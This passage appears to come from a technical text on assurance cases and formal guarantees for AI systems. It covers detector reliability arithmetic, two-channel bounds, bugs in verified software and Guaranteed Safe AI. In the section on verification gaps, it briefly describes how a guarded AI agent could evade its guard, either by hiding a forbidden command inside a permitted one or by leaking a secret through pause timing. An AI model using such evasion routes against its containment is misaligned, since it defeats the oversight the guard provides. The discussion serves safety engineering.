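The team identified two hazards, which were missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. They judged that a driver could often make up for the first by braking, but would have no chance to counteract the second. When a collision is less than four seconds away, their requirements for the network include the following:

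- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It gives no more than 0.1 percent false positives per image within 80 metres.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

The last requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 7 percent of images, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of two or more misses in five images is

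1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042,

which is more than four times the 1 percent allowed. To meet the requirement, the network could miss the pedestrian in only about 3.3 percent of images.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it empirically for SMIRK. A reader of the case still has to decide whether 93 percent is enough. Part of the evidence for the requirements was a formal inspection, but the inspectors came from the organisations that ran the project.

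The project shows that an independent team can use AMLAS to produce a complete case. This took a lot of work, with 34 documents, data sets and other items, even though SMIRK does only one task in a deliberately narrow setting. The team warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also learned that simulated images are especially limited as examples of things that are not pedestrians, which a detector needs so that the vehicle doesn't brake for those things.

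### A case fragment for the vehicle's obstacle detector

Part of an assurance case for the detector that has to notice the stalled truck might start with the top claim that "the obstacle detector meets its safety requirement on the mapped city streets, in dry daylight, at up to 30 miles per hour."

The vehicle needs 22.5 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour (13.4 m/s) if its brakes slow it at 4 m/s². The engineers therefore require the detector to confirm a stationary obstacle by the time the vehicle is 35 metres from it. This leaves 12.5 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, for the computer and brakes to respond. Suppose the hazard analysis allows the detector to miss this deadline on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches.

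| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements: a detector that meets this limit is good enough for the vehicle | Hazard analysis, brake measurements, and simulations of a vehicle whose detector only just meets the limit |
| Data: the recordings represent the obstacles, streets and light that the vehicle will meet | Counts for each combination of obstacle, street and light, and a second person's check of the labels |
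| Model performance: the detector misses the deadline in no more than 1 approach in 1,000 | A test on 20,000 images that the developers never saw, in which it missed 1 percent of obstacles |
| Operation: the detector still meets the limit in the finished vehicle | Track tests, and a monitor that ends automated driving in rain or poor light |

The evidence for the third sub-claim seems too weak, because missing 1 percent of obstacles is ten times the limit. But the detector processes ten images a second and confirms an obstacle when it appears in at least three out of five. If misses in different images are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in three or more of the five is

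10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times better than required.

This argument could fail because it assumes that misses in different images are independent. The vehicle moves only 1.3 metres between one image and the next, so the truck looks almost the same in both. If the network doesn't recognise an overturned trailer in the first image, it will probably not recognise it in the second. In the worst case, the detector misses each obstacle in all five images or in none, and it fails in 1 approach in 100. The third sub-claim and the top claim are then false, although every test result is accurate. Hawkins and colleagues use similar reasoning in one of their examples, where a car compensates for a detector that is 80 percent accurate by taking the majority result from several images.

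The engineers can remove the assumption by testing whole approaches instead of single images. By the zero-failure bound, 2,995 independent approaches without a missed deadline would support the limit with 95 percent confidence. One purpose of a written case is to list assumptions such as independence, so that a reviewer can ask for this kind of test.

### The BIG argument for the whole system

A detector that meets its limit would still be far too unreliable to protect the vehicle by itself. The first sub-claim is reasonable only if something else, such as a separate laser detector, catches most of what the network misses. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so another part of the safety case has to show this.

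Habli and colleagues propose a structure for that larger case, which they call the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The AMLAS argument about the model is near the bottom and supports an argument about the whole system, which covers the hazards, the backup parts, the people who operate it, and what happens within and outside the intended conditions. If the system uses a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, a further argument covers what that model can do and how its developers control it.

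The top level of the assurance case is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. One of its claims is that no group bears risk without any benefit. Supporting that claim for the vehicle would mean asking what pedestrians gain from a taxi service that mainly benefits its passengers.

The structure of an assurance case should let a reader trace a harm to people down to a decision about the model. The York researchers did this for an AI that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can cause serious harm. On 2,160 past cases, the AI recommended a large change in 35 percent, while clinicians had made one in 3 percent. After the researchers retrained the AI with a penalty for large changes, it recommended one in 8 percent.

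The hazard analysis led to an improvement, but the AI still recommended large dose changes more than twice as often as clinicians made them. The test also measured doses rather than patient outcomes. A team would need better results and outcome data to claim that the AI was no worse than clinicians.

### Templates and comparisons with a baseline

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviews 112 studies and offers patterns for four problems that are common with AI:

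- Developers discover some hazards only by testing the finished model.
- Nobody knows the right answers, so the team compares the AI with an existing process.
- The model keeps changing, so the team has to compare each version with the last.
- A system has to meet several numerical limits, which may conflict.

The review found that comparative arguments often leave out how safe the baseline is and how much worse the AI would have to be to fail, and that at most about 10 percent of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. The patterns therefore require a team to name the baseline, set the limit in advance, and state which changes require it to recheck the case.

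The study tries the second pattern on a government process for scoring bids from suppliers. Two people used to score each bid, and in the new process a language model replaces one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for the human and the AI. The study concludes that the new process is no worse.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid in 200. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the AI could have doubled the inconsistency without this test detecting it. The study also sets a limit of 5 percent on the increase in risk, but then compares that limit with the 2.8 percent rate instead of the increase. The limit would have allowed the new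 process to be inconsistent in 8 percent of cases if it had been applied to the increase. Agreement between two reviewers also doesn't show that they are right.

Still, the pattern makes these problems easier to find, because it puts the baseline, the limit and the measurements next to each other.

### A car that takes instructions

Some newer driving systems accept instructions in ordinary language, which creates hazards that older patterns don't cover. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for one such system, SimLingo. (VLA stands for "vision-language-action", a kind of model that takes in images and text and produces actions.)

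The analysis covered nine ordinary driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and identified what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. A standard hazard analysis would stop there, but this one also listed safe instructions and what should happen when the car follows them, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless. The same instruction can be safe or dangerous, depending on the traffic. The results became two patterns, one for arguing that a system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

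This is a useful way to organise the problem, but it falls far short of showing that SimLingo would be safe on a road. The case's context is a driving simulator, and one reason given for accepting safe instructions is to avoid too many of the simulator's penalty points. The top claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe", and Yu and colleagues don't compare it with any baseline. One possible baseline is the same car with instructions switched off, which would let engineers measure whether taking instructions from passengers causes more collisions.

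### What a sound case establishes

A safety case is sound, in the everyday sense, if its evidence is accurate and relevant, its assumptions are reasonable, and each claim is well supported by the claims or evidence below it. A sound case gives a competent reader good reason to accept that the system is safe enough for the stated use and setting. Unlike a proof, it does not guarantee its conclusion. Even if all its evidence is true, the system can be unsafe, for example because nobody thought of a hazard.

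An assurance case still depends on human judgment when it includes numbers. In the detector case, the calculation of 1 in 100,000 is correct, but someone had to judge whether misses are independent, whether the recordings resemble the streets, and whether 1 miss in 1,000 approaches is acceptable.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate confidence in an assurance case while the system is running. Their example is a car that parks itself and brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They use a hazard analysis to find which conditions matter, such as fog, rain, light and speed. They combine these conditions with uncertainty about the data, the model and the testing in a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one thing depends on others. As the car measures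 its surroundings, the Bayesian network updates an estimate of how well the detector is working and how uncertain that estimate is.

This addresses a weakness of written cases, which don't change when fog or other conditions do. But a condition that the engineers left out of the network cannot lower the estimate, and people still have to decide what estimate is too low. They also have to check what the software learns. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined the limits on safe operation by fitting a decision tree to simulation runs. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the resulting rules allow speeds up to 43.8 km/h, forbid speeds from there to 56.6 km/h, and allow higher speeds again if there isn't too much rain. Higher speeds don't make parking safer, so an engineer would have to recognise that rule as a quirk of the simulation data and keep it out of the safety case.

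## Placing a proved guard inside an assurance case

A proof about a guard can also be one piece of evidence in an assurance case, alongside tests and expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend this combination in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI" by treating the learned component as an untrusted black box, assuring the guard strongly, and relying on the learned component as little as possible.

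Both come from critical systems engineering rather than AI, and they say they were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

### Reasoning from critical systems

Engineers of flight controls mainly try to keep faults out of the system, because they know how conventional software works and can check its design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for learned components, so they rely on fault tolerance, in which another part of the system catches the component's errors before they cause harm.

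Understanding a system also makes testing more informative. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. If earlier analysis has made them 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, then after the same test it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without failing. A simple guard can have this advantage.

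*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks the traditional process into eight steps. These include the familiar stages, from describing the environment to verifying that the program meets its requirements, as well as a separate check that the requirements deal with every hazard and an assurance case for the whole.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to failures in the step before design, when engineers check the requirements against the hazards, and say that failed verification has caused none. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

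Proving that a guard's program is correct strengthens verification, but it does not fix a missing requirement. In aviation, verification is the step that has failed least, even though the industry mostly verifies software by review and testing.

The process also shows why a guard is needed. In civil aviation, no single fault may cause a catastrophe. If the vehicle had to meet the same rule, its learned controller could not be the only thing preventing a collision with the truck. When engineers have only weak evidence for one component, the design has to include another that compensates, such as a guard or a *diverse* second channel (a separately developed system that does the same job in a different way).

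### Several layers of protection

*Defence in depth* means having several layers of protection, so that a failure in one does not lead directly to harm. In a nuclear power station, one system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system steps in when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, but keeps it running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The limitation system reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

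Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose there is a cardboard box in the road. The main AI recognises it and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard can't tell a box from a rock, so it would brake hard at the last moment. Between the main AI and the guard is a second AI system, with its own perception, that looks only for obstacles. It doesn't recognise the box either, but it detects an obstacle early enough to change lanes.

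The middle layer has only weak assurance because it depends on learned perception, but it still helps if it reduces the number of emergency stops. It helps much less if it shares the main AI's perception of the road, as it does in several published designs.

Adding sensors does not necessarily solve this problem. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted where she was going.

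### Why two failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose two protection systems each fail on 1 in 1,000 *demands*, or occasions when the system needs to act. As with Butler and Finelli's voting programs, we can multiply the rates to get one joint failure in a million demands only if the failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to layered defences against attacks on AI.

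The two systems' failures usually aren't independent, partly because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10 percent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each system's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is 100 times the result of multiplying their overall rates. For the vehicle, the hard demands might be obstacles in low sun or heavy rain.

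The probability that both systems fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance. The covariance measures how strongly the two systems tend to fail on the same demands, and engineers rarely know its value.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) identifies a case in which multiplication is justified. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

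Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". *Perfect* means that it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. They leave out random hardware faults, which engineers can add separately. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let *p*_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The derivation has four steps:

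1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. Knowing which it is says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

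The result is:

*P*(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. This multiplication would not be justified if 0.01 were B's failure rate, because B could fail on the same demands as A.

The bound is an average over the guards that a development process might produce. If 1 in 100 such guards has a flaw, a company that installs one guard design across its fleet has a 99 percent chance of no failures of this kind and a 1 percent chance that every vehicle fails on up to 1 demand in 1,000. The average is at most 1 failure in 100,000 demands, but there may be no fleet that fails at that rate.

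### Doubts that affect both channels

Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the AI fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the guard's developers may have misunderstood it too. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the project went well, with *p*_A = 0.0001 and *p*_B = 0.001, or badly, with *p*_A = 0.0019 and *p*_B = 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is about 0.000018, nearly twice the earlier bound. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, confirms that the original result does not solve this problem.

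Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to add a probability *C* that some common cause defeats both channels:

*P*(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B, approximately.

They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. With the earlier figures, the total is 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. If better engineering reduced both *p*_A and *p*_B to 0.0001, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just above 1 in 100,000. More evidence about either channel then hardly helps, and engineers need to look for what the channels share.

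*p*_B is also hard to establish. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience estimating it. A machine-checked proof supports a low value but not zero, because the specification might be wrong. If a test of the finished guard reveals even one failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the guard.

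The result applies better to a guard's decision rule than to its sensors. A program that compares a distance with a threshold could be perfect, but a laser sensor has a failure rate that varies with conditions, and its failures may coincide with the AI's. Engineers therefore have to account for the sensor separately.

### When the guard intervenes without need

A guard can also fail by acting when it should not. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign that a data link had failed. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were still trying to regain control.

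The monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so a proof of its program would not have prevented this.

Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the system was probably designed this way to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

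For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, they combine both kinds of failure in one bound. In simplified notation it is:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁(*M*₁ + *F* × *p*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *G* × *p*₂).

- *c*₁ is the cost of a missed danger and *c*₂ the cost of a needless intervention.
- *F* is how often the main system does something dangerous.
- *G* is how often an imperfect monitor would intervene needlessly.
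- *p*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching dangers, and *p*₂ the probability that it is imperfect at staying out of the way.
- *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates of each kind of failure caused by shared parts, such as a common sensor.

A *p*₁ of 0.001 already greatly reduces the first risk, because it multiplies a rate *F* that is low to begin with. Needless interventions come from the monitor and any shared parts. If these interventions have serious consequences, *p*₂ might have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that *G* is also small.

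The vehicle's guard makes a decision every half second, or 7,200 an hour. If one decision in a million led to needless braking, the vehicle would brake needlessly once every 139 hours. If the AI created a real danger once every 1,000 hours, about seven of every eight interventions would be needless, and each needless one could cause a rear-end collision. Even a flawless program would sometimes brake needlessly, because the worst-case switching rule sometimes triggers braking when the AI was about to slow down anyway.

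Engineers can make the response milder, for example by slowing the vehicle before braking hard. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several simple guards, each designed for one setting, such as slow traffic or a motorway. The vehicle then needs another trusted component to recognise which setting it is in.

### The combined argument for the vehicle

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous vehicles with this kind of design. They make separate claims about the learned sensor, the guard that detects trouble and the action that restores safety, and a further claim that the three work together. For each claim, they list reasons it might be false, including "overzealous guards" and situations that are difficult for both the guard and the learned sensor.

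For the vehicle and the stalled truck, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Main support | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| With correct inputs and working brakes, the guard stops the vehicle before any stationary obstacle in its lane, whatever the AI proposes | Proof about the switching rule and its program | Whether the formal statement captures the safety requirement |
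| The brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s² or more | Measurements | Whether the sample covers worn tyres and bad surfaces |
| The guard's laser detector reports obstacles in time | Geometric proof for stationary obstacles above a certain height, and sensor tests | Whether low or moving obstacles need another safeguard |
| The AI alone would fail to stop on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 2,995 test approaches without a failure | Whether the tests resemble real streets |
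| The guard seldom brakes without need | Long test drives in ordinary traffic | How many needless stops are tolerable |
| Nothing is likely to defeat the AI and the guard together | Design analysis and deliberate fault injection | What value to give *C* |
| The hazard list is adequate and the remaining risk is acceptable | Hazard analysis and independent review | Almost everything |

The last claim covers far more than stalled trucks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and a simple forward-braking guard addresses only some of these. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, often creating a hazard without a collision.

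Suppose the truck encounters one stationary obstacle an hour. A failure probability of 0.00002 per encounter would allow one truck an average of one collision every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 10 hours a day, would drive that many hours in five days. The real collision rate could be much lower because the bound rests on pessimistic assumptions, but the argument does not establish that it is.

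To claim no more than one collision in 100 million hours, the engineers would need *p*_A and *p*_B to be about 0.0001 each and *C* to be almost zero. Even 0.0000001, the smallest value of *C* that Littlewood and Rushby suggest as plausible, would by itself be ten times the target rate.

### Objections from both sides

Someone who wants to rely on proof alone would object to the figure for *p*_B. The proof covers every output the AI could produce, but the combined argument turns it into a probability that depends on an assessor's opinion. On this view, engineers should extend the proof to cover more of the problem. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a research proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, aims to do this with a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

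Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these cover only three of their eight steps, although the others may be implicit. The proposal does not explicitly include hazard analysis, the check of requirements against hazards, or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most prone to failure. A more detailed world model would let the proof cover more about the road, including how tyres behave on ice. But someone would still have to judge whether the model was right, so the case would still depend on opinion, about the model instead of *p*_B.

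A supporter of component-level assurance would object that the guard itself needs good perception, and probably a learned component, to tell a pedestrian about to cross from one waiting at a bus stop. Bloomfield and Rushby largely concede this. They describe a choice between simple guards, which engineers can assure but which intervene crudely, and more capable guards, which depend on AI that nobody can yet assure to the same standard. They accept that both approaches have merit and that real designs will fall between them.

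The bound partly supports this objector. Making the AI ten times more reliable reduces *p*_A × *p*_B as much as making the guard ten times less likely to be imperfect, and with a better AI the guard also needs to brake less often. The disagreement is then about how much weight to give the evidence for the AI. Engineers can check part of that evidence in service by recording each time the guard intervenes and working out afterwards whether the AI would have stopped. If the AI would have failed on clearly more than 1 approach in 1,000, the assurance case's claim about its failure rate is false, even if the guard has prevented every collision.

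## Whether a proved property matches the real system

On an icy road, the vehicle can hit the truck even if the proof about its guard is correct. The main objection to formal guarantees is that any of them can fail in this way.

The proofs for the vehicle and for the agent at the bracket company depend on the same six kinds of assumption:

| Assumption | Vehicle | Bracket agent |
|---|---|---|
| The formal property captures the requirement | Stopping before the truck is what people need | Staying in the project folder is enough to protect the designs |
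| The model covers the surroundings | The brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s² or more | Files and networks behave as the model describes |
| Sensors report the true state | The laser gives the right distance | The guard's record of files and permissions is accurate |
| Complete mediation | Every command to the motor and brakes passes through the switch | Every file access and message passes through the guard |
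| Timing | The monitor decides every half second | Nothing changes between the guard's check and the action |
| The fallback is available and safe | The backup works, and stopping there is safe | Refusing the request does no harm |

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Ordinary software provides some evidence about which assumptions fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that have machine-checked proofs and run copies of a service on several servers. The team read the code, tested the systems with lost and duplicated messages and disk errors, and found 16 bugs.

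| Location | Bugs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crash, lose data or give wrong answers |
| Verification tools | 3 | In two cases, the tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | An incorrect program could pass |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules the servers use to coordinate, and they are notoriously hard to implement. During a study of more than eight months, the team searched specifically for protocol errors and found none, whereas mature unverified systems contain many. So the proofs were effective for the parts they covered. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of interface code, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines each.

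The team studied only three prototypes and concentrated on source code and specifications, so the study could under-represent faults elsewhere. The counts can't be used to estimate how often a vehicle's guard would fail, but the individual bugs show how each kind of assumption can go wrong.

### Wrong properties and wrong models

If the network delivers a customer's payment request twice, the server should make the payment only once. IronFleet's program removed duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew this and that their definition of the property did not include removing duplicates. The proof was correct, but a user with a different definition could have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

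Chapar had a simpler error in one of its example programs, in which a user uploads a photo and then posts about it. Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo, but the check tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail. The PocketFlow specification that placed no limit on documents had a similar flaw. Tan's γ is the rate at which such gaps let bad results through.

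Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking that the proof then fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of the code to do this. It can find program behavior that the specification doesn't cover, but it can't detect when something people need is missing from both the program and the specification.

Chapar's model of its surroundings was also wrong. Its algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could keep an update from ever reaching the users of another server and block later updates too. A duplicated message could overwrite a new value with an old one. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested also had a wrong model of its surroundings, in its case of the physics.

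### Sensor errors, unguarded routes and late decisions

When the vehicle is travelling at 6 m/s, its switching rule allows the AI's command only if the gap to the truck exceeds 9.375 metres. Suppose the gap is really 9 metres but the laser reports 10. The switch lets the AI accelerate, and half a second later the vehicle is 0.375 metres too close to stop, so it hits the truck at about 1.7 m/s.

If engineers know that the laser is never wrong by more than a metre, they can add a metre of margin to the rule, but they then have to show that this error limit holds in heavy rain and with a dirty lens. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions, describes how an observation error can lead to an unsafe decision and persist when the system updates itself.

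Complete mediation can fail if the AI has a route to the outside world that the guard doesn't cover, such as a forgotten network connection. It can also fail if the guard interprets a request differently from the program that carries it out.

Verdi had a bug of the second kind. Its server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but did not distinguish them from those inside a user's text. A user who put a line break in the right place could make one request run as two commands, after which the server matched answers to the wrong requests. The same flaw could let a guarded agent hide a forbidden command inside a permitted one.

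Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their containment proof applies to a model of the software that leaves out hardware, timing, programs running at the same time, and side channels. A side channel carries information by an unintended route. For example, an agent could reveal a secret through the length of its pauses between permitted requests. Moon and Varshney recommend combining the proof with a sandbox, which isolates the program from everything it doesn't need, and with a review of the small boundary where actions enter the running software.

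A late decision can be as dangerous as a wrong one. If the gap really is 10 metres, the backup can stop the vehicle in time only if the next decision comes on schedule. If it comes a tenth of a second late, the vehicle is moving at 7.2 m/s with 6.04 metres left. It needs 6.48 metres to stop, so it hits the truck.

Many proofs show that a program never gives a wrong answer, but a program that never answers also meets that requirement. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar did not cover whether servers would always respond, and 9 of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In a vehicle, engineers can add a separate timer that applies the brakes if the monitor is late, but then they have to assure the timer as well.

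### Fallbacks that fail when needed

A fallback usually has to work when something else has already gone wrong, and those conditions are hard to test. Verdi's recovery code, which nobody had verified, had three bugs of this kind:

- The server periodically saved a complete copy of its data, but erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps lost data.
- A crash could leave the last entry in the server's log half-written. The server then crashed again every time it tried to restart.
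- If a temporary error kept the server from opening its saved copy, it assumed that no copy existed. It could then answer as if it had never stored anything.

In a fourth bug, a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server by sending a catch-up request. It could then do the same to the next leader and eventually bring down the whole system. The crash happened in code that a tool had generated from verified code. The proof did not cover memory use.

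The proof about the vehicle similarly covers the backup's braking rule, but not whether the backup's computer has power. Even a working backup is unsafe if it stops the vehicle on a railway crossing.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

If proofs fail because of what they leave out, engineers could try to include more. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing so with three components:

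- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of a collision stays below a stated limit.
- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the result.

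A verifier needs a world model to prove anything about outcomes, such as whether a steering command leads to an injury. Without one, it can only prove how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where a specification holds in every possible world and so needs no model. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications, from none to a complete description of everything people might want. One system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

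People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and that the verifier should have to check every case. This makes the proof more reliable, but it can make the system very cautious. If a pedestrian on the kerb might step out at any moment, a vehicle 2 metres away may travel at no more than 4 m/s (about 9 mph). It must slow down further as it gets closer, so it would hardly move on a busy street.

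They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

The vehicle's monitor makes 7,200 decisions an hour. If ε is one in a million, the chance that the property fails within an hour could be as high as 0.7 percent, which is far too much for a vehicle. Limiting that chance to one in 100 million would require an ε of about 1.4 in a trillion, which no road test could establish. The formula is pessimistic, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a crash, but it shows that the quality of the model can matter much more than the strength of the proof.

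### The case against world models, and the reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20 percent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

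Dickson's hardest case is proving that a machine that makes DNA never makes anything harmful. Engineers would need to predict what any DNA sequence could do to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the state of a body in enough detail to start the simulation.

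Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

In 2025, a co-author of the proposal replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, and the proof may need nothing more. For DNA, a verifier could check whether any of a virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, which the co-author accepts for the sake of caution.

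This answers the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But it creates a new specification gap by replacing "harmful" with the narrower property "able to enter a human cell". The check would not cover another route to harm that Dickson had mentioned, in which someone inserts the DNA directly into human cells.

The reply also concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The approach works best where the science is well understood, as with power grids and supply chains. Critics responded that supporters cite the dangers of very capable general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but turn to narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are possible. This criticism seems right about the most ambitious claims, but it applies less to a vehicle's brakes or a medical device, where engineers want a guarantee about a narrow system.

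*Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that the proposal verifies a fixed AI against a fixed model, so it doesn't account for an AI that acts on mistaken beliefs about the world and settles into bad behaviour. This is a problem for proofs about how the AI behaves. It matters less for a guard like the one in the vehicle, because the guard's proof covers every command the AI could give, whatever it believes.

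Supporters also expect AI to help write the world models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested this on games and on open-ended situations. Of 135 game models written by language models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The language models tended to add things that weren't in the games, such as an extra level of bidding, while in open-ended situations most left out things they should have included.

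An exact match is a strict test, since two models can differ on paper and still behave alike. But if a model leaves out a person, a verifier can correctly prove that nobody in the model gets hurt, and the proof won't cover the missing person. AI that writes proofs faster would not correct the omission.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to try to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

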